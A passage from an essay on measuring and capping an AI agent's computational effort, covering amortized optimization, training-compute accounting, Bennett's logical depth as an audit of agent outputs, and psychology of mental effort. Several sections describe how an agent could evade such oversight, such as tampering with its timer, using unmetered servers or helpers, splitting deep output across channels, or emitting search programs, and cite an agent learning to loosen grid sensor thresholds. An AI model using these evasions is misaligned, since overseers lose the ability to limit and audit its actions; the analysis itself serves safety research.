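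The evidence from reasoning models is more mixed. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared models trained to answer directly with models trained to reason in writing first, whose outputs were 7 to 15 times as long. On general tasks, no reasoning model matched a direct-answer model trained with the same amount of computation. On reasoning-heavy tasks with open-ended answers, reasoning models came close to, and sometimes reached, the best accuracy available for their run-time computation. They fell well short of it on multiple-choice tasks. In machine translation, *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) found that thinking before translating raised the cost and lowered the quality score by just over one point.

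Theory also suggests that the rate for converting stored effort into run-time effort depends on the task, so a designer can't use one number for every task. In the mathematical model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), drawing more candidate answers beats more training when the scorer is good and the task is fairly easy, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

### What a hint is worth

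An agent may also receive part of the answer along with the task. Sunehag accounts for this by fixing an information allowance of λ bits and defining the least work as

w(λ) = the least work in any run that reaches the required performance with at most λ bits of extra input.

Take again the search for a secret string of n bits, but let a hint give the first λ bits, so that the agent tests only strings that begin with them. If the right string is the last one it tries, then

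w(λ) = 2ⁿ⁻λ.

Each extra bit of the hint halves the number of tests. With n = 22, about the number of bits that specify a delivery route, the agent needs 4,194,304 tests without a hint, 2,097,152 with one bit, 4,096 with ten bits and a single test with all 22. An agent limited to 4,096 tests therefore needs a hint of at least ten bits. These counts hold only for this search procedure, and a better algorithm might need fewer steps.

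Sunehag defines an agent's grasp as the performance levels it can reach with each amount of work, at a fixed information allowance. Training can improve grasp by making good answers more likely. Suppose two models use the same work per attempt, but one succeeds in 10% of attempts and the other in 40%. The first needs 22 attempts to have at least a 90% chance of at least one success, while the second needs five.

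Work-reducing information is anything the agent has stored that lowers its least work, all else being equal. It can be a table of answers, but a short rule may reduce the work as much. One of Sunehag's examples is a row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its right-hand neighbour's. Finding one cell's colour after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But most of the intermediate colours cancel out, so the answer depends on only two of the starting cells. A program that uses this fact only has to scan along the row and combine those two.

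How much computation stored information saves depends on how the agent would otherwise solve the problem. A stored delivery route saves an agent 39.9 million operations if it would otherwise use brute force, but only 40,989 if it would use dynamic programming. A measure that counts stored information by the work it saves would have to specify the alternative method.

Sunehag measures the work of gaining an ability separately, as acquisition depth. This is roughly the least work needed to get a system from a given starting state to one with the required ability, when it receives little outside information. Suppose ten workers each suit exactly one of ten jobs, and the matches can only be found by trial. Finding them can take 45 trials, but afterwards each request takes a single action. A real training run gives only an upper limit on acquisition depth, because a better method might have reached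 the same ability with less work. Acquisition depth also depends on the starting state, since adapting a trained model usually takes far less work than training a new one.

### Three ways to charge for a training run

Suppose a model uses 500 billion parameters per token, and training it on about 33 trillion tokens takes 10²⁶ FLOPs. If each decision is a 1,000-token answer, it takes 10¹⁵ FLOPs. A designer could count only the computation for the current decision, spread the training computation evenly over all decisions, or add all of it to every decision.

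| Decisions over the model's life | Current decision only (FLOPs) | Training spread evenly (FLOPs) | Training in full (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10¹⁵ | about 10²⁰ | about 10²⁶ |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁵ | 1.01 × 10¹⁷ | about 10²⁶ |
| 100 billion | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | about 10²⁶ |
| 10 trillion | 10¹⁵ | 1.01 × 10¹⁵ | about 10²⁶ |

If we count only the computation used for the current decision, moving work into training lowers an agent's measured computation. *Think Right* (2025) describes extra training that shortened a model's reasoning and saved 1.27 × 10¹³ FLOPs per question, or 27.3%. If that training took 10²⁰ FLOPs, it would reduce total computation only after about eight million questions. The agent's measured computation would fall from the first question, however much computation the training took.

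Dividing the advance computation evenly among a model's decisions requires knowing how many decisions it will make, which nobody knows at the start. Under this rule, the same answer from the same weights also counts as 50,000 times more effort if the model is retired after a million decisions than if it is retired after 100 billion. An agent that could influence its own use would lower the effort counted for each decision by making more decisions or running more copies.

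Counting all of the training compute toward each decision means counting the same training again every time. A million decisions would add up to 10³² FLOPs, although only about 10²⁶ took place. The computation done during the decision also becomes an almost negligible share of the total. A cap of 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOPs per decision would be only about 1% above the training compute, yet it would allow a billion times the usual computation on a single question.

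Neither way of including training gives a finished model an incentive to compute less, because the amount added for training is the same whether the model writes ten tokens or ten thousand. Including training can affect which model a company builds or uses, and whether an agent trains a helper. The even split is also arbitrary when a model has many uses, because the same training run taught it to plan deliveries and to write poems.

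Sunehag avoids combining the costs at first. For a whole series of tasks, the framework records four totals: information supplied from outside, work spent acquiring abilities, work spent on running and upkeep, and storage. Keeping an ability is worthwhile once

(number of tasks) × (saving per task − upkeep per task) > initial cost,

with everything in the same units. For limiting an agent, separate totals have the advantage that a designer can cap training and thinking independently, and count each operation once, when it happens.

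### When another model did the work

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student can then skip much of the search or trial and error that produced those outputs. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model writes 20 billion tokens of worked solutions, and a student with 10 billion parameters trains on them once. The student's stored effort depends on whether the count includes earlier steps, such as writing the solutions and training the teacher.

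| What the count includes | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Training the student on the solutions | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| The same, and writing the solutions | 2.1 × 10²² |
| The same, and training the teacher | about 10²⁶ |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 80,000 for the same weights. The largest total is hard to defend if the teacher also has a thousand other students, and the smallest would let a developer hide almost any amount of search in the teacher. The teacher need not be a neural network. In Ruoss and colleagues' chess experiment, the teacher was Stockfish, whose skill came partly from earlier training.

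A single system can also replace search with work stored in its weights. A commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives the example of training a model with reinforcement learning instead of using best-of-n sampling. A cap on the number of samples would restrict best-of-n sampling but not the trained model, which writes only one answer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

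A cap on effort per decision therefore restricts an agent least where its training was most thorough. If the electricity-grid agent earned reward for loosening sensor thresholds during training, it could loosen them again afterward in a single pass, because it would already have learned the exploit and would not need to search for it.

Stored optimization is weaker in unfamiliar situations. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, 2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of a searching engine. It came third of six in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. The engines could work out what to do from the new position or rules, while the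 network had to rely on patterns from ordinary games.

The network's knowledge of the rules carried over to chess variants much better than its strategy did. It chose legal moves 99.4% of the time in Chess960 and 96% of the time in Horde. On Lichess, its Chess960 rating was no lower than its rating in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this is because its opponents, many of them human, also rely on memorized patterns and so also play worse in Chess960.

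Millidge argues that this dependence on training probably makes amortized agents much safer. A direct optimizer with more computation can do something entirely unlike its past behaviour, but an amortized agent tends to stay close to what it learned. Sudden jumps in ability are therefore less likely, and designers can shape the agent's behaviour by choosing its training data. If dangerous actions are improbable in that data, more computation should make the agent better at avoiding them.

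The chess results support part of this argument, since the network's strategy weakened as the game changed. But they don't show that the agent becomes harmless. In the Horde variant, the network kept making legal moves, though most were poor. An agent controlling real equipment could similarly keep giving valid commands in a situation it had misunderstood.

Millidge also acknowledges that a network might learn to search internally, which would make an apparently amortized agent partly a direct one. In 2022 Millidge thought this would be difficult within a single pass, because networks had a fixed number of steps and no loops, but noted that search could form across several passes if a model could store notes between them. These limits are less reassuring now, because researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside chess networks and reasoning models routinely write long chains of intermediate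 steps. People can also build a search program around an amortized model, as one commenter expected.

Another commenter questioned whether training data keeps an agent close to safe behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own exploration supplies the data, and developers with more computation usually let the agent explore more. If it explores widely enough, it will find the same extreme plans as a direct optimizer, and training will store the ones that earn reward. To prevent this, the designer would have to find those plans and remove them from the data, which the commenter suspected would be as hard as removing them from a search.

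## Logical depth as a measure of the computation behind an output

All the measures so far require someone to watch the agent at work or to know how its developers trained it. An overseer who sees only a finished file can still ask how much computation it must have taken to produce. Charles Bennett, who also devised the method for reversing a computation, gave that question a mathematical form in 1988. The logical depth of an object x at significance level s is

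depthₛ(x) = the minimum running time of p, over all programs p that produce x and have at most K(x) + s bits.

Here K(x) is the description length of x, and s is a margin of extra bits. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) treats programs as competing explanations of an object. The shortest program is the most plausible explanation, and its running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. A longer program may produce the object sooner, but its extra bits are ad hoc assumptions.

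In logical depth, program length only determines which programs qualify, and the measure then depends only on their running time, whereas Levin cost trades length off against running time.

### Coin flips, zeros and an endgame table

The results of a million coin flips and a string of a million zeros are both shallow, because each has a program that is close to the shortest possible and runs quickly. The coin flips almost certainly have no short description, so a program that stores and prints them is close to the shortest, and it finishes in about the time it takes to write a million symbols. A very short loop writes the zeros just as quickly.

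A chess endgame table lists, for every arrangement of a few pieces, whether the position is won, drawn or lost with best play. Sunehag uses it as an example of an object with a short description and a large depth. The rules of chess determine every entry, but a short program has to compute the entries, for instance by working backwards from the checkmates. Seven different pieces can stand on the board in 64 × 63 × … × 58 ways, or about 3.1 trillion. Counting whose move it is gives about 6.3 trillion positions. At 20 legal moves per position, the program must check about 125 trillion moves.

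Part of that depth is due to size, since 6.3 trillion zeros also take 6.3 trillion steps to write. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) gives a more extreme example, the string that records which programs of fewer than n bits eventually halt. For n = 20, the string has about a million bits, like the coin flips, but 20 bits and a little code are enough to describe it. Those 20 bits give the number of programs that halt, and the code runs all the programs side by side until that many have stopped. It finishes only when the slowest of these halts, and no computable function of n can bound how long that takes.

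### What the margin does

Suppose the delivery agent hands over a file with the shortest routes for 1,000 rounds, and the overseer already has the distances. Brute force again takes 400 bits of code, dynamic programming takes 600, and a stored copy of the routes takes about 21,800. If no other program does better, the file's depth depends on the margin as follows.

| Margin (bits) | Fastest program that qualifies | Depth (operations) |
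|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brute force | about 40 billion |
| 200 | Dynamic programming | about 41 million |
| 21,400 | Printing the stored copy | about 10,000 |

With no margin, the depth would be the running time of the shortest program, however slow it was. Switching to a reference machine on which dynamic programming took 399 bits would then cut the depth a thousandfold. With a margin, programs that are nearly as short and much faster count too. The size of the margin also indicates how strong the evidence for a long computation is. If every quick program for a file is at least 20 bits longer than the shortest program, each has at most about a millionth of the shortest program's prior weight.

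If the margin is too wide, every string becomes shallow. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) note in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* that once the margin allows a program containing a literal copy of a string, the string's depth falls to little more than the time needed to print it.

Depth can also fall very suddenly as the margin grows. Vitányi (2019) proves in *Logical depth for reversible Turing machines* that, among strings of n bits, the largest drop in depth from one more bit of margin grows faster than any computable function of n. (The proof repairs an earlier one that did not account for strings with several incompressible programs.) An object therefore has a curve of depths, one for each margin. Changing the reference machine shifts description lengths by up to a constant, which can move the measurement along the curve by that many bits. The measured depth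 may therefore change enormously where the curve is steep.

### Why fast processes do not make deep objects

Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability. He called this the slow growth law. The argument is easiest with Bennett's original definition, which differs slightly from the one above. It admits a program if the program can be compressed by at most s bits.

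1. Suppose x is shallow. Then some program p produces it quickly, and nobody can compress p by more than s bits.
2. A fast process, with a program q of c bits, turns x into y. Running p and then q produces y quickly.
3. Anyone who could compress the combined program by much more than s + c bits could recover p from the result, and so would have compressed p by more than s bits. That is impossible, so y is shallow too, at a margin of about s + c.
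4. If the process uses coin flips, they become part of the combined program. The chance that a string of flips can be compressed by 20 bits or more is about one in a million, so y can be deep at a margin 20 bits wider only with that sort of luck.

Bennett illustrates the slow growth law with a flask of sterile broth. One bacterium can quickly fill it with a culture. The flask's depth increases when somebody adds that bacterium and hardly changes while the bacteria multiply. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the same culture to appear without the first bacterium, but the slow growth law makes this extremely improbable.

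### Auditing an agent from its files

The law suggests a way to check an agent's meter. Suppose the meter records a billion operations, but the agent delivers a file that would take at least a quadrillion to produce from everything the agent received. The metered computation almost certainly cannot account for the file. Either the agent used a computer that the meter doesn't cover, or it obtained deep material from a source the overseer doesn't know about. The check applies whether the agent rented a server, released a helper or tampered with the timer. Vitányi gives a book of number theory as a human example. All its theorems follow from a few definitions, so its description is short, but deriving them takes so long that the book's existence is evidence of a long history before it.

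To measure the computation behind an agent's output y, the overseer first has to decide what to count as the input x that the agent received. Relative depth is the running time of near-shortest programs that produce y from x. If x includes the agent's trained weights, this measure excludes the work done in training; otherwise, it includes that work. Sunehag's version of depth, which allows for systems with stored state, makes the choice of x explicit.

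An agent could defeat the audit by disguising its output. Bennett points out that two shallow objects can be deep relative to each other. For example, the agent can generate a string of coin flips and reverse each bit of a deep file where the corresponding flip is 1. The result looks like coin flips too. If the agent sends the flips and the result through separate channels, an auditor who sees only one finds a shallow object, but anyone who has both can quickly recover the file.

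Bennett also describes "ambitious" objects, which start a long computation when run but contain no evidence that anyone has already done it. The source code of the brute-force planner is an example. If an agent outputs a search program instead of an answer, the output is shallow, and the search runs only after the output has been audited.

### Attempts to estimate it

No procedure can compute depth in general. Bennett notes that one can prove that an object is deep, with exponential effort, but not that it is shallow. The auditor knows a 400-bit program that produces the file of routes, so K is at most 400. To show that the file's depth at a margin of 20 bits is at least a billion steps, the auditor could run each of the more than 10¹²⁶ programs of up to 420 bits for a billion steps and check that none produces the file. To show that the file is shallow, the auditor would need to prove that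 some fast program is within 20 bits of the shortest, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs for all but fairly simple objects. An overseer with unlimited time could therefore prove that an agent had done too much computation, but in most cases couldn't prove that it hadn't.

Researchers have looked for substitutes for logical depth. *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010) uses the time a computer takes to decompress a file and calls it a lower bound on logical depth, but that seems wrong in general. A compressed file is usually longer than the shortest program for the same output, by an unknown amount. Its decompression time is therefore an upper bound, and only if the definition of depth allows programs that much longer than the shortest. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025), a review of complexity measures, lists logical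 depth among those that are uncomputable or infeasible and says that researchers have to approximate them by compression or with learned models. It advises checking how good each approximation is and which way it is biased. For an audit the bias could be severe, because a compressor cannot shorten a pseudorandom string, however long the generator ran.

The most direct recent attempt, *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025), covers only systems of facts and rules in which each state follows from a finite, known set of predecessors. It defines the derivation depth of a starting fact as 0, and that of any other state as the height of the tree of steps leading back to the starting facts. A program can calculate this depth exactly by working up from the starting facts. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) proves that derivation depth matches Bennett's depth, relative to the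 starting facts, up to a constant factor.

The proof assumes that the length of the whole derivation, written out step by step, is at most a fixed multiple of its height. Searches violate this badly. Brute force on the delivery round has a serial depth of 26 but takes 39.9 million operations, about 1.5 million times as many. Derivation depth also requires a list of the facts and rules, and nobody has made one for most of what a language model writes.

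Epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure proposed by Finzi and colleagues, is easier to estimate than logical depth. The area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss gives a rough estimate. But epiplexity measures how many bits an observer learned, so it can't replace a count of computational steps.

### Related measures of depth

Several theorists have kept Bennett's idea and changed what they count. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, replace running time with the extra description length that a time limit makes necessary:

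(length of the shortest program that produces x within t steps) − K(x).

For the file of 1,000 routes, a limit of 100 million steps excludes brute force, and the shortest remaining program is dynamic programming, so the file's computational depth is 200 bits. With a limit of a million steps, storing the routes becomes the shortest method, and the depth rises to about 21,400 bits. A designer who has a step limit in mind can use this measure to find how much stored information an agent would need to stay within it. The later paper *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows that no efficient process can increase computational depth if standard conjectures about hard problems are true.

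Sophistication is the length of the program when we divide an object's description into a program for its regularities and data for everything else. Coin flips are all data, so their sophistication is close to zero. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues prove that sophistication and logical depth nearly agree if we convert each running time into the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long. This conversion makes sophistication useless for measuring effort, because a very short program can count to 10²⁶. The largest training run and a single delivery round would both convert to a few bits, which is well within the error that the theorem allows.

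In *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, Machta counts parallel steps instead of total operations, and does so for typical states of a physical system rather than one particular state. A larger container of gas takes more operations to simulate but doesn't have a longer history, and with enough processors the parallel time stays about the same. For agents, this measure has the same weakness as serial depth, because an enormous parallel search would count as shallow. It is also uncomputable because it depends on the best possible algorithm, though Machta notes that any known algorithm gives an upper limit.

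*Feasible Depth* avoids uncomputability by defining depth for much weaker machines, including some with a fixed amount of memory. A slow growth law still holds, but the definitions apply only to infinite sequences, so they don't give a numerical depth for a file.

### Effort that leaves no trace

Even a perfect estimate of depth would be a poor measure of an agent's effort, because depth is the least work that could plausibly have produced the output. An agent that found the 1,000 routes by brute force delivers the same file as one that used dynamic programming. At a margin of 200 bits, that file has a depth of 41 million operations, which leaves out the other 39.9 billion that the brute-force agent performed. Similarly, in the stopping problem, a plan worth 0.98 could have been the agent's first draw or its fiftieth, and its depth would be the same either way.

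A system can even lose depth by running longer. Bennett gives the example of a cellular automaton that starts from a simple pattern and builds up structure, so its depth increases with age. After an extremely long run, its state looks random and a program that stores the state can reproduce it quickly, so its depth no longer reflects the long computation that produced it.

An overseer also can't tell from an object's depth who did the computation. Copying an object, padding it with zeros or adding some noise hardly changes its depth, though noise weakens the evidence. An agent that downloads an endgame table therefore has a file as deep as the one the table's makers computed. The audit shows that someone did the computation at some time, but the overseer still has to find out who and when from server logs or other records.

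The most serious problem for mild optimization is that a single decision is usually too short to be deep. Naming one of 20 legal chess moves takes 4.3 bits, so a program that names the move is always within a few bits of the shortest. A large Leela network that evaluated 100,000 positions before moving would use about 7.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, but this computation would not make the move any deeper. A delivery route has the same problem, since naming one takes only 21.8 bits. With the program lengths above and a margin of 20 bits, any program of up to 420 bits qualifies. The overseer would therefore need a file of about 20 routes before a program that stored them as a list became too long to qualify and the file could count as deep. An agent penalized for the depth of each output separately could avoid any penalty by delivering one route a day.

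Collecting all of an agent's outputs would help with an agent that makes thousands of related decisions, but not with one that needs only a single extreme plan. "Make as many paperclips as physics allows" is a short sentence, so it has low logical depth no matter how long the agent searched before choosing it.

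## How mental effort is measured in people

A chess move gives little evidence of the thinking behind it, whether a person or a machine chose it. But psychologists have studied mental effort in people for decades by timing them, questioning them, filming their pupils and offering them money. People are also the best-studied embedded agents that limit their own thinking. They often settle for an adequate plan when a better one would take more thought, even though nobody penalizes them for thinking longer.

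### How much a brain could compute

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOPs per second would be enough for a computer with the right software to do any mental task a person can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

| Method | FLOPs per second |
|---|---|
| Model the signals between brain cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up from the retina, assuming that it detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
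| Scale up from neural networks that predict the retina's signals | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up from neural networks that classify images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Divide the brain's power by Landauer's minimum | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
| Compare communication inside brains and computers | from 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith gives the first method the most weight. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells, and a typical cell fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOPs for the effect of each signal gives the range in the table.

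The second method estimates how much computation an artificial system needs to do roughly the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that the retina does 10⁹ calculations a second, based on its detection of edges and motion. The retina does much more than that, and networks that predict its output more fully use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The whole-brain estimate also varies with the scaling factor, which ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000 depending on whether one compares the mass, cells, synapses or energy use of the brain and retina.

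The energy method assumes that the brain runs on 20 watts and that every operation erases one bit. The resulting upper limit on the brain's computation isn't strict, because the brain's operations need not resemble FLOPs or erase bits.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is under 10%. The estimates differ widely mainly because neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a behaving animal, and don't know which details matter for the task. Carlsmith's longer version, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), adds that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures.

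These are estimates of how much computation would be enough to match the brain's abilities, not counts of the computation the brain performs. Carlsmith compares the problem to studying a steel bridge to find out how many bricks it would take to build another bridge. One can learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but the number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel has no clear meaning.

Total capacity is also a poor measure of effort on a task. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could do the brute-force delivery agent's 39.9 million additions and comparisons in 40 nanoseconds. A person doing one every two seconds would need two and a half years without sleep. A person can apply only a tiny part of the brain's capacity to a delivery round.

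### What people give up to avoid thinking

Psychologists have therefore tried to measure effort through people's choices. Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, had 43 people choose between two decks of cards on a screen 500 times. Each card showed a number. If the number was blue, the person said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck, the colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time, so the person could usually keep answering the same question. In the other, it matched only 10% of the time. The experimenters didn't tell participants about this difference.

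On average, people took 68% of their cards from the easier deck, and 84% of them chose it more often than the other. Kool and colleagues tested several other explanations. People believed the session would last an hour whatever they chose, so they had no reason to pick the easier deck to finish sooner. Fourteen people made more mistakes on the easier deck but still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they had never noticed any difference in how often the colours changed, yet they chose the easier deck 71% of the time. An agent can evidently learn to avoid mental effort without knowing that one option requires more of it.

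*The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* replicates the result in a much larger sample of 811 people, who chose the easier option 65% of the time. But a preference for one deck doesn't show how much people would give up to avoid the other.

*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured the price of mental effort in dollars. It used the N-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the person says whether each matches the one N places earlier. After practising every level, people chose between a harder level for $2.00 and the 1-back for less, starting at $1.00. The offer for the 1-back rose if they chose the harder level and fell if they didn't. Each adjustment was half the size of the last, so after six choices the two offers were about equally attractive.

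Young adults valued $2.00 for the 4-back the same as 98 cents for the 1-back, so they gave up $1.02 to avoid the harder task. Adults aged 63 to 88 gave up $1.60. The amount they gave up rose with N even after Westbrook and colleagues controlled for accuracy and response time, and pay depended on maintaining effort, not on correct answers. The difference between age groups is less certain. *Aging and Economic Preferences*, a 2023 meta-analysis, found no significant overall effect of age on willingness to make an effort, although a few studies suggest one for mental effort in particular.

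People will even accept pain. Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020), in *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, offered a choice between 20 seconds of the N-back and 20 seconds of heat on the forearm. Both came in five levels, which they adjusted to each person's ability and sensitivity. People chose the heat about 28% of the time, and more often as N rose. The formula that best fitted their choices was

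cost of effort = k × N²,

where k varies from person to person. By this formula the 4-back is four times as unpleasant as the 2-back. In Westbrook's experiment, however, the money that people would give up grew roughly in a straight line with N. The task was the same, so the shape of the curve seems to depend on what people trade their effort against.

People don't always avoid mental effort. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports experiments from 2024 in which many people were indifferent between two similar levels of difficulty, and some preferred the harder one.

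### Ratings, response times and pupils

Asking people how hard they worked is cheaper. The NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire, has them rate a task on several scales, including how much mental activity it demanded and how much effort they made. Westbrook and colleagues used it along with timings and accuracy. These are the averages for their 25 young adults:

| N | Accuracy (0 is chance) | Response time (ms) | Rated demand (0 to 21) | Rated effort (0 to 21) |
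|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.42 | 592 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 714 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 734 | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 713 | 16.4 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 687 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 640 | 18.4 | 15.6 |

Response time rises up to the 3-back and then falls. Judged by response time alone, the 6-back would seem easier than the 2-back, although people found it far more demanding and performed much worse on it. They were probably guessing more. Rated effort levels off after the 4-back while rated demand keeps rising, which suggests that people stop trying harder once a task is too hard for them. A measure of how much a task demands can therefore be a poor measure of how much effort a person puts in, and vice versa.

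Response time is a better measure of mental effort in tasks where more thinking reliably helps. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 12 million games. Players thought longer in positions where further computation improved the move more, and the pattern was clearer in stronger players. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* compares people's pauses with the behaviour of an artificial agent that can imagine a sequence of actions before it moves. Each imagined sequence is one search step, so response time in people corresponds directly to search steps in the agent.

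Pupil size can be used to track mental effort from moment to moment. In 1966 Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty had people memorize short strings of digits, and found that their pupils widened with each digit they heard and narrowed with each one they repeated back. Pupils also respond to light and excitement, so researchers have to control for both. Da Silva Castanheira et al. (2026) combined pupil measurements with self-reports and choices to study whether people avoid risky decisions that feel like hard work.

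If all these methods measured the same thing, people who avoid effort on one should also avoid it on the others. Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues (2023), in *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, tested this in six studies with 663 people, using the card-deck task, the money task and a set of reasoning puzzles on which the intuitive answer is usually wrong. No two of the three correlated above 0.1. A questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking correlated weakly with the money task (0.17) and the puzzles (0.18), and not significantly with the card-deck task.

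Noise may be part of the problem. Mækelæ and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people's scores on the card-deck task correlate at only 0.61 when they take it twice. But that much noise would weaken a strong correlation without hiding it. It seems more likely that the methods measure different things, such as skill, the desire to do well and what else the person would like to do. With every method, people on average avoid the harder version of the task, so each works for comparing conditions within one experiment, but the methods are much worse for ranking individuals.

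### What hard thought takes from the body

The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, but researchers usually estimate that a demanding task raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%, so energy use may not explain why thinking hard feels effortful.

Five percent of the brain's 20 watts is one watt. A round of the N-back in Westbrook's experiment lasted about five minutes at most, so even if the easy version had needed no extra energy, the hard one would have used only about 300 joules more. Young adults gave up more than half of their pay to avoid the hard version, although that difference is less than a tenth of a kilocalorie, or the energy in a small pinch of sugar.

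The theory that self-control uses up blood glucose was popular for some years, but later experiments did not support it. Matthew Gailliot, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported in 2007 that acts of self-control lowered blood glucose and that a sugary drink restored people's willpower. Daniel Molden and colleagues measured blood glucose more precisely in 2012 and found no drop. They also found that people persisted longer after rinsing their mouths with a sugar solution without swallowing it, which can't have supplied fuel. Florian Lange and Frank Eggert twice failed to reproduce the benefit of the drink in 2014. In 2016, 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants tested the underlying claim that self-control weakens with use, and found an effect close to zero.

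A newer proposal links mental effort to the buildup of waste in the brain instead of the use of fuel. Antonius Wiehler and colleagues (2022) had 24 people work on hard mental tasks for more than six hours while 16 others did easy versions. Brain scans that detect particular chemicals showed that glutamate, which neurons use to signal to one another, had built up more in the hard-task group, in a region at the front of the brain that is active in self-control. That group also came to prefer rewards that were quick and easy to get. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that hard thinking becomes harder to sustain because the brain has to clear the glutamate away.

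This is one experiment with small groups, and it can't show that the glutamate caused the change in preferences. It also covered a long working day, while Kool's participants came to prefer the easier deck in less than an hour. A slow build-up of glutamate could explain their preference only if it affected their choices much sooner than Wiehler and colleagues tested, or if people were avoiding the build-up in advance.

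### What effort is a cost of

If energy use isn't the explanation, it is odd that people find thinking effortful. *Toward a Rational and Mechanistic Account of Mental Effort* (2017), a review, reports that most researchers agree that people dislike mental effort and that this dislike comes from limits on cognitive control, the ability to override habits and keep to a goal. According to the review, it is unclear where those limits come from and why they would make control feel unpleasant.

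One answer is opportunity cost. Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else the mind could be doing. A person can pursue only one or two demanding things at once, so working on a dull sum keeps them from doing something better. Online chess fits this account well because players could save any second they spend on one move for a later one. Russek and colleagues reproduced the main features of players' thinking times with a simple model based on how much using up that time hurts a player in the game.

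But time alone can't explain the laboratory results. The easy and hard options took equally long in Vogel's experiment, and Westbrook and colleagues kept the pace the same at every level, yet people still gave something up to avoid the hard options. A defender of opportunity cost can reply that the 4-back occupies the whole mind, while the 1-back leaves room for daydreaming. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test unless someone can measure the value of daydreaming.

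Another answer is that control is a kind of labour. Kool and Botvinick (2014) cite evidence that people find exerting control intrinsically unpleasant and do it reliably only when they have an incentive, much as they trade work against leisure. *Wagers for work* notes that people's resistance generally grows with the demands on working memory and control, but that researchers do not know which parts of either cause it.

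If people disliked mental effort only because they run up against their limits, those with more ability should dislike it less. The evidence is mixed. In the money task, Mækelæ and colleagues found that people with better working memory gave up slightly less money to avoid the hard levels. But among the 811 people in the larger card-deck experiment, those with higher IQs avoided the harder deck more, with a correlation of 0.21. This may be only because they noticed sooner which deck was harder.

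The third theory measures the cost in bits. Alexandre Zénon and colleagues proposed in 2019 that effort reflects how far a situation forces the mind away from what it would do by default. For a single required response,

cost in bits = log₂(1 ÷ probability of that response by default).

For the card decks, suppose that a person is by default 90% ready to answer the same question as on the last card. A repeat then takes 0.15 bits and a switch takes 3.32. The easier deck, which switches one time in ten, takes 0.47 bits per card on average, and the harder deck, which switches nine times in ten, takes 3.0. This difference depends on the default, because the two decks are equally predictable. A person who adjusted fully to each deck would need equally few bits for both. The theory therefore has to assume that people keep some readiness for the old question even when they could learn that a switch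 is more likely.

A penalty of this kind depends on the amount of selection, not the number of steps. It uses the same kind of divergence from a baseline that Goldilocks' Law uses to measure optimization pressure. An agent under this penalty would have a reason to stay close to its ordinary behaviour, which is closer to mildness than what a penalty on computation would encourage. But the agent would also have a reason to change the baseline that defines its ordinary behaviour.

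### Practice makes the same work cheap

People change their defaults by practising. Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin showed this in a 1977 task where people searched for letters from one half of the alphabet among letters from the other half. After about 2,100 trials, people were fast and accurate. Their search had also become what the researchers called automatic, meaning that it needed little attention and hardly depended on how many letters they were looking for. Schneider and Shiffrin then swapped the two halves, and people needed nearly 1,000 trials to get back to the level they had started at.

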